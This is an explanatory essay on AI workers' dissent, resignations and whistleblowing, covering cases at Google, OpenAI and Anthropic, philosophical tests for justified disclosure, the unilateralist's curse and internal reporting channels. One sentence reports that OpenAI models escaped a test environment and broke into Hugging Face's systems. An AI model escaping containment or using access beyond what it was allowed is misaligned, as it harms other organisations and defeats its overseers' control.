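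In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of employees and managers gathering information for a business decision tended to choose articles that supported their first preference. Real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did. Still, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments concluded that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than following an expert's plan unchallenged.

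The groups in these experiments usually met once, for a short task, and the dissenters were not risking their careers. The results also concern how well people think, and a group can think better without adopting the dissenter's view. Still, a lead developer who already has a sincere objector gains little by asking someone else to play the critic. Hearing the evaluator's full argument before deciding on a recommendation would probably help more.

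### Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Google's part in it and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

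This is the clearest success among the well-known cases, because the employees made a specific demand and the company met much of it within weeks. The result can't be attributed to the petition alone, since resignations, press coverage and protests by outside academics put pressure on Google at the same time. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

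Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 shows how an employer can turn an employee's objection into a departure. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She objected in writing and set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper. She said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her.

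More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the company later promised changes to how it reviewed research and handled departures. It also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, within three months. The paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. The dispute brought it readers, but nobody can say how many it would have had otherwise. Anyone planning a similar objection faces the risk that an employer may treat a conditional offer to resign as a resignation.

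Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the same week, had led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements could restrict what former staff said about the company.

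OpenAI dissolved the team, and eleven days after Leike's post it announced a board committee on safety and security. The timing suggests the committee was a response to his criticism, but Sutskever's departure and the row over exit agreements had also embarrassed the company in the same two weeks. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, that month, so his skills stayed in the industry.

### The resignations of 2026

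Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In his letter, quoted at length in The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had often seen, in himself and inside the company, how hard it was to act on one's values. He planned to write poetry, return to Britain and "become invisible". He named no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so there was nothing specific for the company to correct or for outsiders to check.

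Zoë Hitzig, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, left the same week and was much more specific. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next republished, Hitzig wrote that she did not think advertising was immoral. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which required clear labels and forbade advertisements from influencing the chatbot's answers. But she feared that depending on the income would give the company a reason to break those rules later, as she believed Facebook had done with its early promises on privacy. She argued that the danger was greater because users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs on the understanding that it had no hidden agenda.

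Hitzig also proposed alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access for others. An independent board could have binding power over the use of conversations for advertising, or a cooperative could control users' data on their behalf. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* considered Hitzig's warning more concrete than Sharma's but doubted that anyone was listening. Her resignation did not stop the advertising test, which was already under way, but critics can compare her prediction with OpenAI's later conduct.

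Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he suggested agreements between companies on the pace of development, or a temporary ban on some advances. Forlini (2026) nevertheless complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do.

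In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have owned any of its shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up money makes a dissenter's sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the dissenter is right. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he predicted that competition would force it to.

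Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared this with 6.1 million for Leike's post and about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. The gap is weak evidence of who had the better argument. Opposition to data centres was already widespread when Coxon wrote, and Lichtenberg pointed out that repeated exposure can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The support of three Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, was better evidence because they could confirm that colleagues held these fears, although insiders can share a mistaken fear.

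The most visible effect of Coxon's exit was that other people became more willing to speak. Staff at several companies urged executives to pause development, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own worries that week, The Irish Times reported. The political reaction was wider than it had been to earlier warnings, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, with ideas ranging from a compulsory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. But congressional leaders showed little urgency, Solender (2026) observed in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. In October, AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* described a voluntary 308-word pact and judged the country further from governing AI than it had been a few years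 before.

Other events that followed had their own causes. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature must already have passed it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. On 30 November he announced that the company would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Coxon may have hastened these decisions, but OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and many researchers were already alarmed.

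### Petitions that employers endorse

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such progress. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its website soon listed 1,171 (Pacing the Frontier, 2026), and the total passed 1,300 by September.

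Amodei was among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, almost two months before its employees signed, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development.

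The statement is better described as joint lobbying by staff and management than as dissent, because the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed it were not opposing any decision by their employers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive.

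Some signatories went further than their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Such comments can be dissent even when the statement itself is not. The statement also let employees see how many others shared their worry, which John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing. Having executives among the signatories may have made it safer for junior staff to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of discontent.

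In 2025, Amazon employees signed an open letter objecting to the company's use of AI. They wanted renewable energy for every data centre, a say in how Amazon used AI, and a promise not to use it for violence, surveillance or mass deportation (Fortune, 2025). Employees can lose their jobs over such letters. After SpaceX employees circulated one in 2022 asking the company to distance itself from its chief executive, Elon Musk, SpaceX dismissed several of those involved, according to Fortune (2022).

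Employees can dissent even when managers endorse their position, because authority in a company can be divided. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, nearly every employee signed a letter demanding his return, and many threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way within days. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) contrasted that result with the public letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development but did not bring one about. The OpenAI employees could stop the company from functioning, whereas most signatories of the pause letter had no such power over the developers they addressed.

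"Pacing the Frontier" was weak by this measure because nobody threatened to withhold work if the government did nothing. It did show politicians that the people building AI wanted the option of slowing down. Chief executives later called for restraint, but this is not evidence that the petition changed their minds, because several had already said much the same.

### The argument over staying or leaving

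Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He kept his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw the two men as reaching opposite verdicts on the same reasoning. The case for staying usually has four premises:

1. If I resign, the company will give my work to someone else.
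2. That person will be less careful than I am.
3. While I stay, I can make the company's decisions safer.
4. I should choose whatever leads to the least harm.

The first premise, often called replaceability, is rarely entirely true. A company may take months to fill a specialised post, or never fill it. Suppose an employee's work adds harm h, the company has a probability p of replacing the employee, and the replacement's work would add harm r. Resigning changes the expected harm from h to p × r, so it increases that harm only if r is greater than h/p. If the chance of replacement is 80%, the replacement would have to do more than 1.25 times as much harm as the employee for resigning to make things worse.

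The calculation reverses for someone whose work prevents harm. If a safety specialist resigns and the chance of an equally good replacement is 80%, the company loses, on average, a fifth of the protection that person provided. The same argument can favour leaving for an engineer who makes models more powerful and staying for an evaluator who finds their faults. The effect of resigning also depends on where people go next, since an engineer who leaves to join a rival may change little.

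The second premise, that someone worse will take the job, is most plausible for jobs with real discretion. A careless lead developer could recommend releasing the health assistant with no warning. If a programmer who follows a fixed specification resigns, the successor's conscience matters less than their competence. People also have a motive to believe this premise, because it gives them a reason to stay and keep their salary and equity.

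Marks wrote that developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Staff at every company can believe that their rivals are more reckless, but they cannot all be right. Coxon replied, in a thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that joining the race on these grounds requires extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He thought that a private company had no right to take such a gamble.

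Amodei answers that the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful developer can lead others to match its standards. For example, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's speed also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that the company could set an example from second place. If Amodei is right about recruitment, his example also supports the case for leaving, because it means companies notice why skilled people refuse to work for them.

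The third premise, that staying makes decisions safer, is true for some employees but not others. If the health assistant's evaluator resigned before the launch, the company could still ship on time, and it would lose the person who best understood the three failures. By staying, the evaluator could at least press for checks on real conversations after release. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged AI workers who remained in their jobs to ask how to use the leverage that staying gave them. She did so when announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

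Hirschman's officials show how this premise can go wrong, since a person can always hope for more influence over the next decision. One safeguard is to write down in advance what would count as influence and by when. The evaluator might decide to leave if the company has not paid for a pharmacist's review within three months. Without such a limit, no amount of failure would count against staying. People who leave can also strengthen those who stay. Coxon's colleagues, for example, used his resignation to press their executives.

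The philosopher Bernard Williams challenged the fourth premise in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will accept. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to take the job, particularly as his family needs the money. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, because following it would mean treating his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.

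A critic can reply that George is protecting his own conscience at the expense of anyone the weapons kill. That reply is strongest if George really would slow the research down, so it depends on the first three premises. Williams's point applies only to work that a person's convictions condemn, so it does not require every worried employee to resign. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, and had come to believe that companies should stop racing to increase those abilities. Hubinger's job is to find ways of making models safe, so he can share Coxon's fears and still believe in his own work.

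## When whistleblowing is justified

Jacob Coxon and Zoë Hitzig explained in public why they had resigned, but did not publish confidential documents. An insider who hands over test results or internal messages needs a stronger justification, because the company usually owns the information and the insider has usually signed a promise to protect it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when such a disclosure is justified. They also disagree about which acts count as whistleblowing.

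### Two definitions and four hard cases

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice directly. A practice is illegitimate if members and society do not accept that the organisation has the authority to engage in it, so a lawful practice can qualify. Someone who only suggests a better way of doing something legitimate is not a whistleblower.

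Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), argues for a narrower definition, in which whistleblowing is a public accusation against an organisation that an insider freely chooses to make to an outside party. Jubb considers this necessarily disloyal, because the insider overrides the organisation's rights over confidential information. The insider's motive is irrelevant to Jubb's definition. Other writers usually expect a whistleblower to be trying to solve the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. An engineer who exposes a fraud purely to collect a reward is therefore a whistleblower for Jubb but not for them.

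The two definitions differ on whether a report to an internal hotline is whistleblowing. Near and Miceli count it if it reaches someone other than the immediate supervisor, because it bypasses the chain of command and challenges managers' authority. Jubb excludes it because no outsider hears the accusation. In *Internal Reporting*, Ethical Systems also prefers to distinguish such a report from whistleblowing and calls it "internal reporting". *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* describes how Susan Ray reported that a nurse at a Canadian hospital was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. After getting no result inside the hospital, she went to Ontario's nursing regulator. Near and Miceli would call her a whistleblower from her first report, but Jubb would do so only once she approached the regulator.

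Near and Miceli's definition also includes internal auditors and others whose job is to report wrongdoing, whereas Jubb's requirement of free choice would exclude many of them. This difference matters for AI evaluators, whose job is to report bad results. But neither definition covers the objection that the health assistant's evaluator made to the lead developer, because it went up the ordinary line of command.

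A public resignation that reveals no secret, such as Hitzig's, also falls outside both. It is a protest, which can take as much courage as whistleblowing but does not breach confidentiality.

A leak to a journalist is the easiest case because it is whistleblowing under both definitions if the documents show wrongdoing. An employee who leaks the launch date of a harmless product is not a whistleblower under either definition.

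A conversation with an outside safety researcher is harder to classify. Under Near and Miceli's definition, it counts as whistleblowing only if the researcher can do something about the problem, for instance by alerting a regulator. An engineer who only wants to know whether a worry is sound is asking for advice. Jubb would also require a public accusation, which rules out a private conversation. The engineer and the listener may see the conversation differently. In *Those who listen*, a researcher who had heard three people's accounts of fraud in financial services accepted two as legitimate whistleblowing and dismissed the third. Whether or not the conversation counts as whistleblowing, it may break the engineer's contract if it includes company secrets.

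Near and Miceli's definition is more useful to someone deciding what to do, because it lets them compare going to a hotline, a regulator or a newspaper. For AI, the definition should cover the disclosure of dangers as well as wrongful practices, since a team can build something dangerous without doing anything wrong. No single standard of justification will suit every case under a definition this broad. A leak to a newspaper requires better reasons than a call to a hotline because it can do far more damage.

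### De George's conditions

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in a 1981 paper about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He was asking what Ford's engineers should have done. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the result, which De George offered as a rule of thumb. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if they meet three conditions:

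1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors do not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public if they meet two more:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
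5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The reasoning behind the list is that preventing serious harm to the public outweighs loyalty to an employer. The last two conditions protect the whistleblower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people do not have to make huge personal sacrifices for others, especially when the sacrifice will probably achieve nothing.

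Suppose the lead developer has rejected the evaluator's objection to the health assistant, and a week remains before launch. A wrong dose can kill, and the test suggests that many users would receive dangerous advice, so the harm is serious enough. The evaluator has told a superior but has not approached the executives, a hotline or the board, so De George would not yet allow a leak. That seems right, because the executives may have seen only the lead developer's summary, and they could postpone the launch in an afternoon.

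Requiring whistleblowers to exhaust every channel is unreasonable if the company is slow. A board that meets four times a year could keep the evaluator waiting until long after the launch. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* has a later wording of the conditions that solves this. Under it, whistleblowers have to use only as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. The evaluator could write to the executives and the board at once, ask for an answer within three days, and go to a health regulator if none came. This demand seems realistic, since the journalist who wrote about whistleblowers for Transformer found that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they turned to the media or legislators.

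It is less clear that the evaluator has a duty to go outside the company. The transcripts, with a pharmacist's opinion, would convince an impartial observer that the assistant sometimes gives dangerous doses, but might not convince them that releasing it with a warning is wrong, because nobody has tested the warning. The evaluator also can't have strong evidence that a disclosure would work, since a regulator might intervene within days or take months to open a file. De George's conditions would therefore permit an external report before the launch once the internal routes had failed, but would probably not require it. Once the assistant has injured people, a duty is much more plausible, because the evidence is stronger and a recall would prevent further injuries.

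### A danger that is severe, uncertain and legal

De George wrote about a car with a known defect. Suppose instead that a researcher at an AI company believes its next model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that kills 5,000 people. The tests are ambiguous, and no law forbids the company from training the model or using it internally. Outsiders may have no way to learn of the danger unless the researcher tells them, because, as Transformer points out, catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model's public release.

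None of the five conditions mentions the law, so legality alone does not stop the researcher from speaking, though it may affect whether a statute protects the disclosure. The first obstacle is the condition about harm, because De George wrote of harm that the product "will" do, and there is a 98% chance that this model will do none. The condition should also cover risks. A 2% chance of 5,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths, and we would want a bridge engineer to report a 2% chance of collapse.

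However, expected deaths cannot be the whole test. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a million can multiply that by eight billion people to get 8,000 expected deaths, which would seem to justify almost any leak. The researcher therefore needs evidence for the 2% figure that other people can examine, not just a sincere feeling that the risk is about that high.

The researcher may satisfy the condition about internal channels and gain nothing. At a company whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe, the chief executive may accept the estimate and still go ahead because competitors will. Further internal reports would then be pointless, since everyone at the company already knows about the problem.

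The condition about evidence is the hardest to meet, because reasonable experts can disagree about the same ambiguous results. De George's standard still makes sense as a condition for a duty to tell the public, but it is too strict for a confidential report to a regulator, who can demand the rest of the company's evidence and need not publish anything if the worry proves mistaken. For such a report, the researcher should need only enough evidence to justify an investigation.

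The condition about success also fails, even in TU Delft's milder version, which requires good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable downsides. Suppose disclosure would lower the risk from 2% to 1.5%. It would probably not change what happens, but it would save 25 lives in expectation. A better condition would compare the expected reduction in harm with the downsides of disclosing, including those for the researcher.

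Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers have demoted, bullied and fired whistleblowers, and that some have gone to prison. Boot therefore asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory, or admirable but beyond what duty demands. The answer can depend on the method. A researcher may have a duty to send a regulator an anonymous report, even if they have no duty to give a newspaper interview that would end their career.

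Disclosure may be justified even if it does not prevent the accident. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes a view on which disclosure is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. This view suits the case well, because people cannot accept or reject a risk they have never heard of. On its own, however, it would justify too many disclosures, since revealing almost any secret might help someone make a better-informed choice.

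### Davis and the insider's own part

In 1996 the philosopher Michael Davis argued that De George's approach, which Davis called the standard theory, does not fit the people everyone regards as whistleblowers. He presented the mismatch as three paradoxes.

The standard theory treats a whistleblower as someone who can spare others serious harm by making a tolerable sacrifice, like a passer-by who pulls a child out of a pond. The paradox of burden is that real whistleblowers often lose their jobs and friends, so if large sacrifices cancel the duty to report, few of them had that duty. The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose deceit, waste or injustice that threatens nobody with injury. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report, so they can seldom have had strong evidence that reporting it would prevent it.

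Davis tested the theory against the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching Challenger the night before it broke apart, and he later testified about the launch decision to the presidential commission. His testimony came too late to save the crew, but most people still think he was right to give it.

Defenders of the standard theory have two replies. The first is that a false account of the accident would itself have been harmful, because the safety of later crews depended on understanding what went wrong. This is convincing in Boisjoly's case. The second is that De George's conditions are sufficient for justified whistleblowing but not necessary, so a whistleblower who fails to meet them may be justified on other grounds. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means that the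 theory can't be used to judge most actual whistleblowers. The philosopher George Brenkert avoids the paradox of missing harm more directly, by basing the duty on preventing wrongdoing instead of harm.

Davis proposed that the duty comes from the insider's own involvement. Oxford University Press quotes him as saying that it derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his theory, people must reveal what they know when all of the following are true:

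- They learned it through their work for an organisation that they joined voluntarily.
- They believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is committing a serious moral wrong.
- They believe that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak publicly.
- Both beliefs are justified and true.

Because this list omits the chance of success, it avoids the paradox of failure. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2024) explains that, on this view, complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. Davis also applies the term "whistleblower" only to people still inside the organisation, whereas Near and Miceli include those who have left.

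In the health assistant's case, Davis and De George would look for different facts. Suppose the company advertises that the assistant underwent a 200-conversation safety test but omits the three failures. The evaluator's work is then helping to mislead patients, so Davis would say the evaluator must correct the record even if nobody listens. If the company never mentions the test, the evaluator has contributed much less to the wrong than the engineers who trained the assistant. De George would ask who has the evidence and could prevent the injuries, and that is the evaluator whether or not the company advertises the test.

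Under Davis's theory, an engineer from another product team who comes across the dosage results has no duty to speak, because they have no part in the wrong, even if a single email would save lives. It seems more reasonable to base a duty to speak on either of two grounds: contributing to a wrong or being able to prevent harm easily. How much a person must contribute to become complicit is a wider question that also affects how much blame an objector deserves.

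The theory gives only limited help with the 2% danger. The researcher could have a duty to speak even if competitors are certain to build a similar model, because the theory does not require that speaking out succeed. But it does require that the company be committing a serious wrong, and the researcher and the executives disagree about whether it is. They may accept the same estimate of the risk and still disagree about whether a private company may impose it on others in return for possible benefits.

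### Loyalty

The traditional objection to whistleblowing is that it betrays an employer who has paid, trained and trusted the employee. EBSCO summarises one version, in which loyalty makes employees responsible for protecting the company from the release of damaging information. Many business ethicists accept a pro tanto duty of loyalty, meaning one that weightier considerations can override. If they are right, whistleblowing always needs a justification.

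Ronald Duska denies that anyone can owe loyalty to a company. In his view, loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting payment, as friends and relatives do. Employment is an exchange of labour for money, and a company will usually end it when it stops being profitable. Robert Larmer replied in 1992 that loyalty does not have to be mutual, since someone can be loyal to a person who gives nothing back. He added that stopping an employer from acting wrongly can be a loyal act.

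Duska is persuasive about companies, but the argument does not cover loyalty to colleagues, which an evaluator may feel more strongly. Those colleagues may have worked on the health assistant for two years and could lose their jobs in a scandal. Loyalty to them is a good reason to warn them and try internal routes first, but it cannot justify letting patients take dangerous doses. Some AI researchers chose their employer because of its stated commitment to safety, and their loyalty to that aim may favour disclosure when managers abandon it.

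Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, questions the assumption that whistleblowing is pro tanto wrong, meaning that its being whistleblowing always counts against it, even when it is justified. Eslami argues that it could as easily be called pro tanto right, and that both descriptions are mistaken. If Eslami is right, a critic would have to show what was wrong with a particular disclosure, such as a broken promise or harm to a colleague, and could not object merely that it was whistleblowing.

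*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) describes two ways to justify whistleblowing. One treats it as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, and the other as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself. On the second view, an evaluator who reports dangerous results to a hotline is doing the job properly and has betrayed nobody. Jing objects that this assumes an organisation already open enough to correct itself. If managers ignore the hotline, the evaluator again has to decide alone whether to report outside the organisation.

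### Confidentiality

An insider who rejects loyalty to the company may still have promised to keep its secrets. Companies have legitimate reasons to demand such promises. Competitors could copy a training method, criminals could exploit details of a security system, and test conversations may contain patients' medical histories. Transformer reports that executives fear protecting whistleblowers could leave staff free to release trade secrets.

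A promise to protect business secrets does not plausibly include a promise to conceal a serious danger from the people it threatens. Those people were not party to the agreement and gained nothing from it. Secrecy also makes insiders a more important source of information. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that proprietary algorithms resist outside scrutiny and presents whistleblower protection as one remedy. Her example is Christopher Wylie, who revealed in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

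The objection works better as a limit on how much an insider may disclose. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) defends some unauthorised disclosures of state secrets, provided the whistleblower acts within suitable constraints and reveals information the public ought to know and discuss. The same restrictions make sense for whistleblowers at companies. The evaluator could give a regulator the three dangerous answers, the failure rate and the dates of the internal warnings without the model's weights or the patients' names, which would add nothing to the case.

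The choice of recipient matters even more when the evidence is dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a whistleblower who published conversations with the model to prove it would also spread the instructions. A regulator with suitable experts could examine the conversations privately. The public might still need to know that the company released the model despite a warning, but it could learn this without seeing the instructions.

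### The unilateralist's curse

An insider can meet a reasonable version of all these conditions and still be mistaken. The risk grows when several people hold the same information and any one of them can release it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the others cannot take it back.

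Suppose that a disclosure would do more harm than good, and that each of five well-meaning insiders has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one of them discloses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten insiders it is 65%. Whoever is most optimistic about disclosure makes the decision for the whole group, even though each insider is usually right.

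Larger groups can be quieter in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone already knows that speaking would be good. This is compatible with the unilateralist's curse, because in that case everyone is willing to act but some people misjudge whether they should.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less ready to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it. The insiders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can allow for the chance of being wrong. Someone inclined to disclose should consider that the other four have probably seen the same facts and held back, which is some evidence against disclosing. The insiders can also defer to a common procedure, such as a majority vote.

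A vote greatly reduces mistaken disclosures. If at least three of the five must favour release, the chance of a mistake falls from 41% to just under 1%. But a vote also blocks some disclosures that should happen. Suppose disclosure would be beneficial and each insider has a 70% chance of seeing this. At least one of the five will almost certainly favour it, but the chance that a majority will is 84%.

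These remedies are difficult to use inside an AI company. Security rules may prevent insiders from comparing evidence, and someone who discusses a possible leak with four colleagues may alert management. The colleagues may also own equity that would lose value after a leak, so their reluctance is weaker evidence against leaking than a disinterested group's would be. Deferring to the executives would be worse, since it would give the people under suspicion a veto.

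The curse matters less when a disclosure is easier to undo. A newspaper story is almost impossible to undo, while a regulator can investigate a mistaken insider's report and close the file. The 41% figure also holds only if the insiders' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading test, their errors will tend to coincide, and the chance of a mistaken disclosure will be closer to 10%.

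Critics of the principle of conformity can reply that fear of reprisal already holds insiders back. If only one in five people who think disclosure is justified go through with it, the chance of a mistaken disclosure by the group drops from 41% to about 10%, even without the principle. The chance of a beneficial disclosure also drops, from nearly 100% to 53%, which suggests that silence is a greater risk than rash leaks in a company with frightened staff. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledged a related difficulty, that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the prevailing opinion of their time.

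Fear is a poor substitute for good judgment because it deters people with strong evidence as well as people with weak evidence. It probably has the least effect on overconfident people, whose judgment is most likely to be wrong. Fear is also not the only restraint on reporting. Near and Miceli cite a survey of American federal employees in which about 80% named the prospect of achieving something as one of their two most important motives for reporting wrongdoing, while about 40% named protection from retaliation.

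The health assistant's evaluator could guard against an error in their own judgement without giving colleagues a veto. With a week left, the evaluator has time to show the three answers to an independent pharmacist, leaving out anything that identifies the product, and to ask one trusted colleague for the best case for release. If the pharmacist thinks the doses are safe, the evaluator has avoided a false alarm. If the pharmacist is horrified and the executives still do not reply, the other engineers' silence is a much weaker reason to hold back.

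## Channels for raising a safety concern inside a company

A week before the launch, the lead developer has refused the request from the health assistant's evaluator, who has no sign that the executives have read the full results. An internal channel might get the results to them. This is a defined route inside a company for reporting a concern to someone other than one's own manager. Whether the results reach the executives in time depends on who receives the report, how soon that person has to answer and whether anyone can delay the launch.

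### What a channel needs

The person who receives a report should have had no part in the decision it challenges. If the evaluator's report goes to the lead developer, the lead developer will be judging their own recommendation. A compliance officer who answers to the chief executive can review the lead developer's choices fairly but will find it harder to review the chief executive's. Company lawyers are also poorly placed to receive reports, because they must act in the company's interest. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, that lawyers who receive such a report have no obligation to pass it to the government.

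Anonymity removes some of the fear, but it protects some people better than others. An engineer who has only heard about the dangerous doses could report them without revealing much about who they are, but the evaluator would be easy to identify because only one person ran the 200 conversations. A good anonymous system also lets the recipient send questions back to the reporter, because otherwise one vague sentence in the report can end the inquiry.

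Whoever receives a safety concern should have to answer it by a fixed date. Otherwise, staff may conclude that reporting is futile. A dated answer with reasons also makes it clear when the person who raised the concern has exhausted the internal channels, which matters under De George's conditions for going public. An appeal to someone else, preferably on the board, offers some protection if the first reviewer was careless or under pressure.

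Companies have most reason to resist a power to delay releases, because it would let any employee block a product. A company could avoid most of that problem by letting the reviewer hold a release only when a report contains evidence that the product might seriously injure someone, and for no more than three working days. Three days would be enough to check the evidence, though probably not to repair the fault. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each conversation could reread all 200 of the evaluator's tests in under seven hours.

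Using an internal channel can be risky even if the company has designed it well. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. This is a weaker reason to go straight to a regulator than the figure suggests, because most people report internally first. AIWI puts the share at 75% among successful SEC cases in 2021. The gap suggests that internal reporting carries some extra risk, but the two figures describe different groups of people, so they cannot show how much. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern at work.

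### One set of facts, two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" covers breaches of law or company policy and dangers to health and safety at work. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Employees, interns and contractors can report either kind. Suppose the health assistant's maker has adopted the same policy.

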